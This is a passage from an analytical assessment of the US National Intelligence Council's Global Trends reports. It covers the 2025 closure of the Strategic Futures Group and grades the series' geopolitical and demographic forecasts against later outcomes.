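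The advice about speed was harder to apply. The NIC wrote in 2012 that individual empowerment would "accelerate substantially" and that all four megatrends would gain momentum, but saying that change will speed up is easier than estimating its rate. Forecasters who respond to past underestimates by predicting faster change everywhere will be wrong about the trends that stall. The NIC made a more useful change in 2017, when it added an annex of five-year forecasts for each region. It made five-year forecasts again in a regional supplement to the 2021 edition. If a trend is moving faster than expected, the NIC can learn this from a five-year forecast in time for the report after next, whereas the people who wrote a 20-year forecast may have retired before it can be checked.

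The NIC only partly adopted the advice on crises, and it kept the word "trends" in the titles of all the later editions. The reviewers had asked it to explain how a shock might arise from a trend or alter one. The 2012 edition gave shocks a prominent place in a table of black swans, but it kept them separate from its four worlds and so did little to explain this. In 2021 the NIC said it would concentrate on long-term trends and say less about "near-term issues and crises". This mostly excluded current news, and the scenarios still had room for future shocks.

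Ideology took the longest to appear in the reports. In 2008 the NIC thought ideological conflicts like the Cold War were unlikely to take root because most states would be busy with practical problems. None of the megatrends or game-changers of 2012 was about ideology, and many foreign readers of the draft still thought it neglected identity politics. By 2017 the NIC saw populism on both left and right as a threat to the liberal order, and expected information "echo chambers" to reinforce countless competing truths, according to Wiener Zeitung's *Düstere Prognose für die Weltlage*. That edition came out two months after Trump's election and about six months after Britain voted to leave the European Union, so the NIC may have been responding to those events more than to its reviewers. In 2021 it described people who distrusted their governments turning to ethnic, religious and cultural groups.

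The NIC could point to some progress on second- and third-order consequences. In 2012 it considered how an American oil boom might affect other countries. It reasoned that if spare production capacity worldwide rose above 8 million barrels, OPEC would lose control of prices, and the resulting price collapse would badly damage oil exporters' economies. The two-day game at Texas A&M that year also matched the suggestion about war games. In 2021 the NIC devoted the middle section of the report to how population, environment, economics and technology interact with each other and with human choices.

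This is a better response than many commissioned studies get, though it is hard to know how much of it the study caused. Overseas readers had complained that the reports left out the US role before the reviewers did, and the NIC had already begun to write more about shocks in 2008.

### Why the reviews cannot settle how accurate the NIC was

The NIC wrote in 2021 that it had reviewed previous editions "for lessons learned", but it did not list those lessons in its foreword. There also seems to be no published 2017 review of earlier editions. The six recommendations of 2012 are therefore the fullest official assessment of the series.

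In these published reviews, the NIC never took a list of forecasts and marked each one right or wrong. It chose which errors to mention, and in 2012 it also chose which of its critics' sentences to print. American analysts had a more demanding precedent in the validity studies of the 1950s, which at least graded old judgements.

A selective review can still show the people drafting the next report which subjects they have neglected. It is much less useful to a President's adviser who wants to know how far to trust a particular forecast. An adviser who reads that the NIC gets directions right can't tell whether it does so six times out of ten or nine, or how many of those directions were obvious.

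The NIC also failed to acknowledge some of its changes of mind. In 2004 it expected energy supplies to be sufficient, in 2008 it expected scarcity, and in 2012 it thought the United States could become energy independent. Adesnik credited the NIC with admitting the first reversal in its 2008 comparison, but criticised it for not mentioning the second. Under the intelligence agencies' own directive on analytic standards, analysts should explain how a new judgement differs from earlier ones. If the NIC had done so for energy, readers would have seen that its view had reversed twice in eight years, which is good evidence of how uncertain the subject was.

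Robert Hutchings, who chaired the NIC when it produced the 2004 edition, and Treverton, who chaired it when it produced the 2017 edition, later compared the reports with events in *Rebuilding Strategic Thinking*. They argued that strategic analysis is not prediction, but that it is still instructive to see where *Global Trends* had been prescient and where it had not. They wrote after leaving office, so this is an informed private assessment, not an official review.

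### The closure in August 2025

On 20 August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced a reorganisation that ODNI (2025) said would shrink her office by more than 40 percent and save over $700 million a year. The office had nearly 2,000 employees when she took over in February and would keep about 1,300, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff*. Gabbard abolished the Strategic Futures Group and a panel of outside advisers called the External Research Council. In a letter to staff, she described both as "hubs for injecting partisan priorities" into intelligence work.

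In a fact sheet, ODNI accused the Strategic Futures Group of neglecting its purpose, and accused "elements of the Intelligence Community's deep state" of using the group to push a partisan agenda. ODNI said Gabbard's team had reviewed the draft of the 2025 report and found that it violated "professional analytic tradecraft standards". It alleged that the draft did so to promote an agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities".

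The agencies' standards require analysis to be independent of political considerations, so analysts who wrote to promote a political agenda would break them. But the standards do not require analysts to agree with a President's priorities. A draft that predicted instability from climate change might conflict with a policy of expanding fossil fuels and still be sound analysis. To support its charge, ODNI would need to show which standards the analysts broke and in which passages. It identified neither the standards nor the passages in the fact sheet or the press release.

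Former officials told *The New York Times* that the report's warnings about climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's former national security adviser, denied that *Global Trends* had ever pursued a political agenda. He called the criticism of its authors "offensive and wrong" and argued that without the report the country might be unprepared for threats such as climate change. Sullivan was not a neutral witness, since he had served in the administration under which analysts prepared much of the draft.

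Paul Pillar, a former national intelligence officer, made a more detailed case in *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, published in The National Interest. He thought the accusations would sound nonsensical to anyone who knew the earlier editions. In his view, probably no intelligence product was further removed from current policy debates, apart from narrow technical work such as estimating the range of a foreign gun. The NIC looked 15 to 20 years ahead and identified problems without proposing solutions.

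The earlier editions give Pillar some support. The NIC's 2008 report, published while George W. Bush was President, included a scenario in which a hurricane linked to climate change severely damages the New York Stock Exchange. The series' interest in climate change therefore did not begin with recent Democratic appointees. But this evidence comes from published reports, so it makes a slanted draft in 2025 less likely without ruling one out.

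In *US Intelligence Community’s 2026 Annual Threat Assessment Ignores Climate Change*, Erin Sikorsky (2026) argued that the political interference came from the administration. In 2019, during Trump's first term, the agencies' yearly threat assessment for Congress described floods, droughts and rising seas as growing dangers. The 2025 and 2026 assessments did not mention climate change. Sikorsky, Josh Busby and Greg Pollack had earlier argued in *Foreign Policy* that destroying the government's capacity to analyse future trends, including climate change, artificial intelligence and public health, put national security at risk. The omission of climate change is consistent with what the former officials told the *Times*, but it does not establish whether the draft met analytic standards.

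The charge against the Strategic Futures Group remains unproven. Only the draft could settle the matter, and neither ODNI nor its critics appear to have published any of it. ODNI could release the draft with its reviewers' objections marked so that readers could compare the two.

The closure was part of a wider shift towards near-term work. In the same fact sheet, ODNI announced that Gabbard had told IARPA, the research agency that had funded forecasting tournaments, to work on near-term gaps instead of long-term concepts. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), published in March, primarily covered the year ahead. As of early October 2026, there was no sign that ODNI had published the 2025 draft or a successor to *Global Trends*.

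A later administration could revive the series, but not quickly. Straight Arrow News pointed out that each edition took months of work under the outgoing administration, and a new President would first have to rebuild the team. When Gabbard closed the Strategic Futures Group, the NIC also lost the unit best placed to review its forecasts, just as more of them were reaching their target dates. She closed it four months before the end of 2025, the target year of the 2008 edition.

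## How well did the reports foresee geopolitical change?

The NIC never published a tally of how accurate its forecasts were, so outsiders have done most of the scoring. One reviewer could hardly imagine a more mistaken report than the 1997 edition, while another found the 2004 edition eerily prescient in places. They disagree partly because they scored different kinds of claims. The NIC named many of the developments that later dominated world politics, including China's rise and North Korea's nuclear missiles, but it often misjudged how far they would go. It also made some plain errors, the worst in 1997.

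### What the reviewers chose to score

In Townhall's *A Look at Government Predictions from 1997*, the newsletter NightWatch condemned the first edition as a whole but examined few of its claims. It mentioned a handful of accurate extrapolations without naming them and saw little point in going through the details. Apart from the economic crisis, it objected mainly to two themes, the decline of the nation-state and of the United States.

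The first objection is reasonable. In the text on ODNI's website, the NIC wrote that an order built on relations between states was "drawing to an end". Yet when banks failed in 2008, national governments rescued them. But the NIC had hedged by adding that the old order remained and that private organisations would not supplant governments. The second objection has little basis in the text. The NIC expected no other power to match American battlefield technology before 2010, and it did not describe the United States as declining.

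Some of the accurate claims that NightWatch skipped were quite definite. The NIC expected Mexico's ruling party to lose its dominance, and the party lost the presidency in 2000 after 71 years. The NIC also expected South Africa to have a smooth succession to Nelson Mandela, NATO to enlarge, and India to keep its nuclear programme and stay out of the test ban treaty. All of this happened, and none of it depended on the world economy.

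Defense One's 2014 review of the 2000 edition covered only conflict and security. It set long quotations on China, Russia, terrorism, Iraq, Iran, North Korea and cyberattacks beside then-current news, without grading them. The judgements were easy to follow, but the evidence did not always support them. For example, the NIC wrote that foreign technology would enable China to integrate its naval and air forces against Taiwan and rivals in the South China Sea. The reviewer said this had happened, but cited a study of how China acquired the technology, which does not show that its navy and air force can fight together.

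The Atlantic published the most favourable review in January 2020, and Defense One republished it as *What US Intelligence Thought 2020 Would Look Like*. Of 13 items from the 2004 edition, it judged six right, three partly right and four wrong. Several of the items were not forecasts. The reviewer counted the "America First" movement as right and a war scare over Taiwan as wrong, but both come from scenarios, the first from a fictional UN secretary-general's diary. The NIC gave neither a probability, so neither should count for or against its record.

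The NIC hedged two more of the six successes. It wrote that global institutions "may be overwhelmed" by the problems they manage, and that nationalism and fear "could fuel" antagonism between China and the United States. Both statements look perceptive now, but neither would have been false if events had gone differently. That leaves three successes: altered alliances, a relative loss of American influence, and the North Korean crisis.

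David Gordon, a main author of the 2000 edition, thought critics misunderstood the exercise. He told Defense One that it offered "explorations, likely and potential changes" rather than predictions. He said the authors knew that unexpected things would happen and were trying to understand the larger forces beneath them. That is a fair defence against the charge of missing a particular war, but it doesn't cover the many sentences in which the NIC wrote that something "will" happen by 2015. Gordon also said that the fundamental thing the authors got right was China, and if the report gets credit for that, its failures have to count too.

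### China

Gordon recalled that the idea of China as a "big Kahuna" in world affairs was not common in 2000. But the NIC had expressed something close to it in 1997, when it wrote that China would preoccupy American policymakers "through 2010 and beyond". It was right about China's importance but early, since Iraq and Afghanistan took up far more of Washington's attention in the 2000s. Barack Obama announced his "pivot" to Asia in 2011.

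*Global Trends 2010*, published in 1997, also predicted that internal problems would stop China from becoming East Asia's dominant military power by 2010. That was correct, because American forces in the region were still stronger. The report rated the risk of war over Taiwan as low and predicted that the dispute would remain unresolved. Both forecasts were correct, but a simple forecast of no change would have been too.

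In 2000 the National Intelligence Council (NIC) was more certain of China's importance than of its future. It called estimates of the country "fraught with unknowables" and considered both that China might disintegrate and that it might become assertive. Many experts expected an outcome between the two, in which Beijing would value peace for the sake of growth. The NIC correctly expected two changes of leadership by 2015, which brought Hu Jintao and then Xi Jinping to power. But it wrote that the influence of Communism and authoritarianism was weakening in China, and that social and economic pressures would increasingly challenge the regime's legitimacy. By 2015 Xi had tightened the party's control over officials, the press and the internet.

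The military claim that Defense One singled out deserves a more cautious grade than the reviewer gave it, because it was right about the direction of change but somewhat early on the timing. China did modernise its navy and air force, and it was building artificial islands in the South China Sea by 2014. But it did not create joint regional commands, meant to make its services fight as one force, until early 2016.

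In 2004 the NIC compared the rise of China and India to the arrival of a united Germany in the nineteenth century and a powerful United States in the twentieth. The Atlantic gave this comparison partial credit, because China's rise had affected world politics far more than India's. A government that prepared equally for both would have prepared too little for China, which became its main rival.

### Russia

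In 1997 the NIC wrote that the Russian central government's loss of authority would "not be easily reversed", because the regions would want to keep the power they had gained. Vladimir Putin reversed it within about five years. He appointed presidential envoys to oversee the regions in 2000 and abolished the direct election of governors after the Beslan school siege of 2004. The Washington Times (2012) rightly listed this claim among the edition's failures.

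The newspaper left out two better judgements from the same chapter. The NIC expected Russia to remain too weak to send forces beyond its close neighbours. It also thought Russian nationalism would most likely lead to an attempt to rebuild a sphere of influence among them, especially in the energy-rich Caspian region. In August 2008 Russia invaded Georgia, which lies on the main pipeline route from the Caspian to the West that avoids Russian territory. The NIC had identified where Russia would be willing and able to use force, though it had not predicted a war.

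The National Intelligence Council corrected its mistake about Russia's central authority in the next edition. By December 2000, with Putin in office for less than a year, it saw a "general drift" towards authoritarianism and noted that tax revenue was moving from the regions back to Moscow. Both trends continued. The council left this change of view out of its list of substantially revised projections.

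The same edition contained a new error, the forecast that by 2015 Russia would be unable to project significant military power with conventional forces. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and began an air campaign in Syria in September 2015, which helped keep Bashar al-Assad in power for another nine years. These events contradict the NIC's specific claim about military reach. They are compatible with Gordon's description of Russia as a great power in decline, as is the trouble the Russian economy was in by late 2014.

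Defense One credited Global Trends 2015, published in 2000, with noting Moscow's potentially disruptive influence in states such as Ukraine. The report did leave open whether Russia would adjust to its reduced status without upsetting the region. But its summary of regional trends attributed Ukraine's difficulty in moving closer to the West to demographic change, economic problems and poor governance, and did not list Russian pressure as a cause.

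By 2004 the NIC thought that Russia's health and demographic problems would limit its global role, and it called Moscow reasserting control over former Soviet states "improbable". The Atlantic's reviewer marked this wrong, citing the invasion of Ukraine and Russian interference in American and European elections. The reviewer credited the NIC with seeing that Putin was stoking nationalism, though the NIC had expected his successors to be exploiting nostalgia for empire by 2020, rather than Putin himself.

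The claim cannot be checked, even against Russia's hold on parts of Georgia and Ukraine, because the NIC did not specify how much control it meant. It was still poor guidance, since a policymaker would have taken it as a reason to worry less about Russia's neighbours.

The full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 came too late to count for or against the 2004 edition, and the 2008 edition had allowed for either a stronger or a declining Russia. The invasion counts most directly against the 2021 forecast about means short of military action, though even that forecast can be defended on a narrow reading. Across five editions, the NIC wrote much more about Russian weakness than about the damage a weak Russia could do.

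### The Korean peninsula

In 1997 the NIC made the unusually clear claim that the next 15 years would "witness the transformation of North Korea" and, as a result, the end of military tension on the peninsula. It was sure enough of this to discuss what purpose American forces in the region would serve afterwards. Many analysts at the time thought the regime might collapse, because North Korea was suffering a famine and had lost its founder, Kim Il-sung, in 1994.

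The claim was wrong. North Korea's regime survived and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. In 2010, the edition's target year, an explosion sank a South Korean warship, which an international inquiry blamed on a North Korean torpedo. Eight months later, North Korea shelled a South Korean island. A forecast of no change would have been more accurate.

In 2000 the NIC still considered Korean unification, which it said might preoccupy South Korea for 10 to 15 years. If Korea stayed divided, the NIC expected the North's weapons to remain a concern for the region and thought North Korea would most likely be able to strike the United States with a missile by 2015. North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile in 2017, two years later than forecast.

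The 2004 forecast was the best of the three. According to The Atlantic, the NIC expected the North Korean nuclear crisis to "come to a head" within 15 years, and expected North Korea to have missiles able to reach the United States well before 2020. It thought the missiles would deter the United States from using force and lead American allies to consider getting their own nuclear weapons. North Korea tested three intercontinental missiles in 2017. Donald Trump threatened war and then met Kim Jong Un in 2018, while South Korean politicians openly debated whether their country should have its own nuclear weapons.

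The forecast was easier to make by then, because North Korea had left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and was openly working on a bomb. But it had not yet tested one, and the NIC predicted both that the weapons would exist and how they would affect other countries' choices. That makes the forecast more useful than a bare warning about North Korea.

### Terrorism and the September 11 attacks

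Neither NightWatch nor The Washington Times mentioned the most serious mistake in the 1997 edition. The NIC wrote in its conclusion that before 2010 "no country, no ideology, and no movement" would emerge on a global scale to threaten American interests. Osama bin Laden had publicly declared war on the United States in August 1996, six months before the report's limited issue. His network, al-Qaeda, bombed two American embassies in East Africa in 1998 and killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States on 11 September 2001. The NIC expected hostile states to use terrorism more, but it did not expect a movement without a state to become America's main enemy.

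The NIC had changed its view by 2000. It expected terrorism to move away from state sponsors and towards loose international networks that used information technology. It thought groups from the Middle East and Southwest Asia were the most likely to threaten the United States, and that Afghanistan would remain a haven for them. *Terrorism related excerpts from Global Trends 2015* also forecast that attacks would become more sophisticated and "designed to achieve mass casualties".

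In this edition, the National Intelligence Council raised the possibility of a terrorist attack on American soil. It wrote that asymmetric challenges, meaning attacks designed to avoid America's military strengths, could arise "on US soil". It also expected some terrorists or insurgents to try to use chemical or biological weapons against American targets, including the United States itself. The Washington Times was therefore wrong to say that the edition did not mention the possibility of such an attack. The newspaper had called that omission, along with the failure to mention al-Qaeda, the worst miss of all.

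The critics are right about the emphasis. The NIC mostly pictured attacks on the homeland as cyberattacks or attacks with weapons of mass destruction. It listed terrorists' usual targets as military and diplomatic facilities abroad, then American companies and citizens. The elements of September 11 were scattered through the report, and an official would have had to put them together. Michael Horowitz told the newspaper that people had noticed the growing threat from nonstate groups in the 1990s but lacked the imagination to see that something like 9/11 could happen. The forecast's grade is therefore "right direction but wrong size."

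The report gave even less warning of the American response. The NIC expected major states to minimise their direct involvement in other countries' internal conflicts, and Afghanistan to remain internationally isolated. By 2010 the United States had about 100,000 troops there, alongside troops from dozens of other countries. Gordon acknowledged that events as big as the wars in Iraq or Afghanistan change the world. A single unforeseen event can therefore make many other judgements obsolete.

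By 2004 the attacks of 2001 had made terrorism central to American policy. In that year's edition, according to The Atlantic, the NIC expected al-Qaeda to lose prominence to more decentralised groups that would use the internet to reach alienated young Muslims. In one scenario, a new caliphate, a state claiming authority over all Muslims, attracted pledges of allegiance online and in ungoverned areas.

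The Islamic State declared a caliphate in June 2014. The European Parliament's *Global terrorism* describes how the group's enclave in Syria and Iraq challenged al-Qaeda's standing, in a year when the number of casualties from terrorism almost doubled. Foreign recruits had become important enough for Vision of Humanity's *Global Terrorism Index 2015* to include a section on foreign fighters in the two countries. The forecast about al-Qaeda's successors therefore came true, although the Islamic State was more centralised than expected while it held territory.

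The NIC got the caliphate's founder badly wrong. It imagined a young preacher moderate enough for the pope to make overtures to him, but the real founder led a group notorious for filming beheadings. An official who read the scenario would have understood how a caliphate might attract followers far from its territory, but had no reason to expect a war against it.

### Iraq's weapons and the wider Middle East

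The 1997 forecast that Saddam Hussein would be gone by 2010 came true in 2003, when the United States invaded Iraq. The NIC did not say how he would fall, but it did foresee the next problem, which was whether Iraq would then have a modern, secular government that did not threaten its neighbours.

The NIC's most quoted and most hedged statement on Iraqi weapons came in 2000, when it wrote that Iraq "could" develop a nuclear weapon by 2015 and, under some scenarios, test a missile able to carry one to the United States. Defense One contrasted this with the discovery, after the invasion, that Iraq had no active programme. The claim can't be checked, because it described only what Iraq could do and the regime was removed before 2015. The NIC was more definite in the 1997 edition, where it wrote that Iraq and Iran would both try to continue their nuclear programmes. It was right about Iran but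 wrong about Iraq, which had ended its programme in 1991, according to the American-led team that searched for the weapons after the invasion.

This error had less to do with the distant future than most of the others. The NIC was wrong about what Iraq was already doing and carried that mistake into its forecast. Long-range reports rely mainly on public sources, but better secret intelligence would have improved this forecast.

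The NIC made the opposite error about Iranian missiles, overstating a real programme. It thought Iran would probably be able to threaten the United States with an intercontinental missile by 2015 and could test one as early as 2001. In 2013 the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research centre, judged that such missiles were becoming a "distant prospect", according to Defense One.

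The NIC was too hopeful about Palestinian statehood. In 1997 it anticipated a Palestinian state in fact, if not in law, by 2010. In 2010, Hamas ran Gaza, the Palestinian Authority administered parts of the West Bank, and Israel controlled most of the borders. In 2004 the NIC again referred to a sovereign Palestine, with Jerusalem as a shared city.

In 2000, the National Intelligence Council wrote that most trends in the Middle East pointed to stagnation and unrest, but that sudden developments might change individual countries. Its first example was "the sudden rise of a Web-connected opposition". Eleven years later, protesters who organised partly on social media helped bring down the governments of Tunisia and Egypt. The forecast can't be checked, because the council wrote only that such a development "might" matter. But the passage described a specific mechanism well before Facebook existed,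 which made it more helpful than a general warning about instability.

### Alliances, populism and globalisation

In 2000 the NIC correctly forecast that American economic, technological, military and diplomatic influence would be "unparalleled" in 2015. Yet reviewers of very different views have treated American decline as the main theme of the series. In 2008 a critic at Common Dreams wrote about the NIC's work under the heading "Predicting America's Diminishing Power". In 2012 NightWatch claimed that every edition conveyed steady decline, and objected that the United States was still the only superpower.

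Much of the disagreement comes from confusing absolute with relative decline. A country can remain the strongest while others close the gap. The NIC forecast this for the United States in 2004, and The Atlantic counted the forecast as a success. It noted that the idea had seemed heretical at the time, and that a writer in Slate had wondered which politician would be brave enough to repeat it.

The NIC also advised readers in 2004 to "bank on" dramatically altered alliances with Europe and Asia. It expected European allies to put the European Union ahead of NATO and Asian allies to adjust to China and India. By 2020 the alliances were under strain, though Trump's complaints about their cost had contributed at least as much as any European preference for the EU. "Dramatically altered" was too strong, since the treaties had survived and NATO had four more members than when the NIC wrote.

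In the "America First" scenario, the fictional secretary-general writes in September 2020 that many Americans are tired of policing the world. That detail is striking, but the same scenario has women as both UN secretary-general and American president. The Atlantic remarked that a woman would have become president in 2016 but for the Electoral College. If that counts as a success, almost any near miss could. The reviewer also acknowledged that the NIC had imagined "America First" groups campaigning against the UN but had not expected a president to share their outlook.

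The National Intelligence Council (NIC) did not make full use of its 2000 forecast about populism when it wrote its 2004 report. In 2000 it wrote that some parties in rich countries would continue to mobilise voters against migrants. Four years later it expected charismatic populists to become a potent force in reaction to globalisation, but mainly in Latin America and Asia. Populists did become powerful there, including Rodrigo Duterte in the Philippines and Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil. But in 2016 populists also won the British referendum on leaving the EU and the American presidency. Populism became a larger force than the NIC had described, including in the countries that had done most to build the global economy.

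The NIC considered globalisation practically irreversible. It said a pandemic or a major terrorist attack could slow or stop it, but otherwise described it as a force "so ubiquitous" that it would shape every other major trend. In January 2020 The Atlantic judged this prediction to be wrong, which seems a little harsh. Trade had grown faster than the world economy until 2008, then levelled off as a share of it. Trump had imposed tariffs on China, and Britain was about to leave the EU, but countries were still far more connected than in 1990. The NIC was right about the direction in the early years but wrong to assume it would continue.

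### The multipolar 2025 and the five-year outlook of 2017

In 2008 the NIC listed the emergence of a multipolar world among its relative certainties for 2025. Some later events support this forecast by showing that Washington could not make other countries follow its policy. Russia fought on in Ukraine despite Western sanctions, India continued to buy Russian oil, and BRICS admitted new members from the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia.

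Multipolarity usually means several powers of roughly comparable strength. In 2025 only China, and not India, Russia or the EU, came close to the United States in military and economic power. The NIC was again right about the direction of change but wrong about its size. American dominance weakened, but power spread less evenly than the NIC expected. In 2012 the NIC made a safer claim, that no country would be a hegemonic power by 2030. That seems on course in 2026, but the NIC did not define the term.

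The 2017 edition's near-term outlook ran to about January 2022. According to a hostile summary of it in The Nation, *Delusions of the US Intelligence Apparatus*, the NIC expected terrorism to spread and worsen before it eased, populism and isolationism to grow in the West, and China and Russia to increase the risk of war between states.

The warning about war was correct. In 2020, Chinese and Indian soldiers killed each other on their disputed border for the first time in 45 years. By January 2022 Russia had massed more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine, and it invaded about six weeks after the five-year forecast period ended. Populism also continued to spread, though that was easy to predict just after Trump's election. Terrorism did not develop as forecast. It worsened in parts of Africa, but worldwide deaths fell well below their mid-2010s peak, and the Islamic State lost its last territory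 in Syria in 2019.

The Nation complained that the NIC had merely projected the obvious features of the present into the future and could not imagine a real break with it. This is a smaller fault in a five-year outlook than in a 20-year one, since most present conditions last five years. The more speculative material was in the scenarios and in a series of invented headlines. One headline, dated 2019, described China buying an uninhabited Fijian island for a military base. In 2022, China signed a security pact with another Pacific country, the Solomon Islands. That is a weak match for the headline, since the country, the date and the kind of agreement were all different.

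### The claims, graded

The table lists 17 claims whose outcomes are known. The last column names the reviewer who singled out each claim, or the part of the report where the NIC featured it.

| Edition | Claim | Outcome | Grade | Source of the selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Saddam Hussein gone by 2010 | Fell in 2003 | Correct | Horowitz and Tetlock |
| 1997 | Moscow's loss of central authority "not easily reversed" | Putin reversed it from 2000 | Wrong | The Washington Times |
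| 1997 | North Korea transformed, military tension over | Nuclear test in 2006, shelling in 2010 | Wrong | The Washington Times |
| 1997 | No movement threatens US interests on a global scale | Al-Qaeda did | Wrong | Report's conclusion |
| 2000 | US influence "unparalleled" in 2015 | It was | Correct | Report's overview |
| 2000 | China able to integrate naval and air forces by 2015 | Modernised forces, but joint commands only in 2016 | Right direction, wrong speed | Defense One |
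| 2000 | Terrorists attack US facilities abroad, increasingly companies and citizens | They did, and also killed nearly 3,000 people in the US | Right direction, wrong size | The Washington Times |
| 2000 | Iraq "could" develop a nuclear weapon | No active programme, regime removed | Not checkable | Defense One |
| 2004 | North Korean crisis comes to a head, missiles can reach the US | Missile tests in 2017 | Correct | The Atlantic |
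| 2004 | Moscow regaining control of former Soviet states "improbable" | Took parts of Georgia and Ukraine | Not checkable | The Atlantic |
| 2004 | More decentralised groups eclipse al-Qaeda | Islamic State and its affiliates did | Correct | The Atlantic |
| 2004 | US alliances "dramatically altered" | Strained but intact | Right direction, wrong size | The Atlantic |
| 2004 | Populists rise, mainly in developing countries | They rose there and in the West | Right direction, wrong size | The Atlantic |
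| 2004 | Globalisation practically irreversible | Trade levelled off after 2008 | Right direction, wrong size | The Atlantic |
| 2008 | A multipolar world by 2025 | US less dominant, only China close | Right direction, wrong size | Report's table of certainties |
| 2017 | Growing risk of war between states within five years | Border deaths in 2020, build-up around Ukraine | Correct | The Nation |
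| 2017 | Terrorism worsens within five years | Worldwide deaths fell | Wrong | The Nation |

Five claims are correct, six have the right direction but the wrong size or speed, four are wrong, and two cannot be checked. None is graded "not mentioned", because the list contains only claims the NIC made.

When the NIC got the direction of change right, it overstated the change more often than it understated it. China's military integration, the alliances, globalisation and multipolarity all changed less or later than it expected, and only terrorism and populism went further. The academic reviewers of 2012 had the impression that the NIC tended to underestimate the rate of change, and these six cases are too few to overturn their finding.

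The sample is not random, so five correct claims out of 17 is not the NIC's hit rate. Reviewers chose 14 of the claims after they knew the outcome, and six of those come from a single article. Adding the 1997 judgements on Mexico, South Africa, NATO and India to the sample would nearly double the number of correct claims, and adding those on Palestine and Iraq's nuclear programme would bring the number of wrong claims to six.

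## How close were the reports' numbers?

The NIC's projections of world population came within 4 percent of the outcome. Its figures for economic growth and energy were mostly too high, some by a third or more. When the NIC's figure differed much from a simple extension of the past trend, the extension was usually closer.

The outcomes below are rounded figures from the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and energy agencies. Each error is the gap between projection and outcome as a percentage of the outcome, so a minus sign means the NIC's figure was too low. A projection counts as correct if its error is less than 5 percent, or if it was for "more than" a number that the outcome exceeded.

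### Population and cities

In 2000 the National Intelligence Council projected that world population would rise from 6.1 billion to 7.2 billion by 2015. A 2015 estimate carried by Newswire was 7.3 billion, which would make the projection about 1 percent too low. The UN has since raised its 2015 figure to 7.47 billion, which makes the projection about 4 percent too low.

In the 1997 edition, the NIC projected just over 7 billion people by 2010. The UN now estimates that the 2010 population was 7.02 billion. The NIC's 2012 projection of 8.3 billion for 2030 looks about 3 percent too low. By the UN's 2024 figures, the world reached 8.3 billion people in 2026 and will have about 8.57 billion in 2030.

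Population is easy to project because most of the people who will be alive in 15 years have already been born. About three-quarters of the people alive in 2015 were at least 15 years old, so demographers could already count them in 2000. If births after 2000 had been 10 percent higher than expected, the total in 2015 would have been less than 3 percent higher. Even a forecaster who simply added 80 million people a year would have come closer than the NIC for 2015 and probably for 2030, though not for 2010.

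The population of a single country is harder to forecast, because people move between countries and death rates can change quickly. The NIC expected AIDS to shrink South Africa's population from 43.4 million in 2000 to 38.7 million in 2015. It grew to about 55 million, partly because treatment kept many infected people alive. The NIC also thought Russia's population might fall from 146 million to as low as 130–135 million, but it was about 144 million in 2015. For both countries, a forecast of no change would have been closer.

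Reviewers did not spot this problem in advance. In the Wilson Center's *The U.S. National Intelligence Council's Global Trends 2015*, a collection of commentaries, the demographic researcher Richard Cincotta called the NIC's approach to population balanced overall. Eugene Carroll, a retired rear admiral, complained in the same collection that the NIC had failed to recognise pandemics such as AIDS, although it had overestimated the effect of AIDS on South Africa's population.

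The NIC's 1997 forecast of the world's urban share was about right, but its starting figure was too low. It expected about half the world's people to live in cities by 2010, up from its estimate of one-third in 1997. The UN announced in 2008 that half already lived in urban areas, according to the Population Reference Bureau's video series *Distilled Demographics*. But the urban share in 1997 was already about 46 percent, so the NIC had forecast an increase nearly three times as large as the real one. "Cities" was also too strong a word, since the United Nations' *WUP2014 Highlights* (2014) put close to half of urban dwellers in settlements of fewer than 500,000 people.

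The NIC projected that nearly 60 percent of the world's population would be urban in 2030. The UN later projected about 60 percent too, but this is weak confirmation because the NIC's figure had come from the UN, as Nancy Brune noted on the NIC's public blog.

In 2000 the National Intelligence Council (NIC) expected the number of people in cities of more than 10 million to double to over 400 million by 2015. The United Nations (UN) counted 453 million in 2014. The projections for individual cities were much less accurate. The NIC projected 24.4 million people for Lagos and 27.4 million for Mumbai, while the UN later estimated about 13 million and 21 million. The projection for Tokyo, 28.7 million, was about 9 million too low. Some of these errors come from where statisticians draw a city's boundary. When the UN adopted a new definition in 2025, its estimate for Jakarta rose from about 11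 million to nearly 42 million.

### World growth and the crash of 2008

Economic growth is harder to project because no part of it is fixed in advance and because errors compound. In 2000 the NIC wrote that world economic growth would return to its rate in the 1960s and early 1970s, about 5 percent a year. From 2001 to 2015 the world economy grew about 3 percent a year at market exchange rates. Over 15 years, an economy more than doubles at 5 percent but grows by only 56 percent at 3 percent, so the forecast implied a world economy in 2015 about a third larger than the real one.

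The Washington Times cited this forecast as an example of treating the present as a blueprint for the future, since the NIC had extrapolated from the boom of the late 1990s. Growth had averaged just under 3 percent over the whole decade, and a forecast of that rate would have been almost exactly right.

Growth was already below the NIC's projection before the worst of the financial crisis that began in 2007–08, averaging only about 3.5 percent from 2001 to 2007. The NIC had warned that a sustained financial crisis could make growth fall short of its projection, and in 2009 world output shrank for the first time since the Second World War.

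The 1997 edition did not mention such a crisis. It projected that income per person would grow by over 2 percent a year until 2010, and did not consider what would follow if growth stopped. NightWatch argued in Townhall that almost all of the edition's judgements rested on continuing world growth, and that the NIC neither stated nor examined this assumption. The NIC did state it, in the growth projection.

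The projection was fairly accurate. Income per person grew about 1.8 percent a year at market exchange rates and about 2.6 percent at purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. Fast growth in Asia made up for the slump in the rich countries. The NIC wrongly assumed that growth would be steady and that the West would be among the main winners.

In 2000 the NIC came closer to describing the danger. It wrote that financial crises would recur, that markets could overshoot, and that a large trade deficit and low savings left the United States vulnerable to a loss of foreign confidence. But it looked for weak financial institutions mainly in emerging markets. In 2008 the weak banks were American and European, and frightened investors bought dollars instead of selling them.

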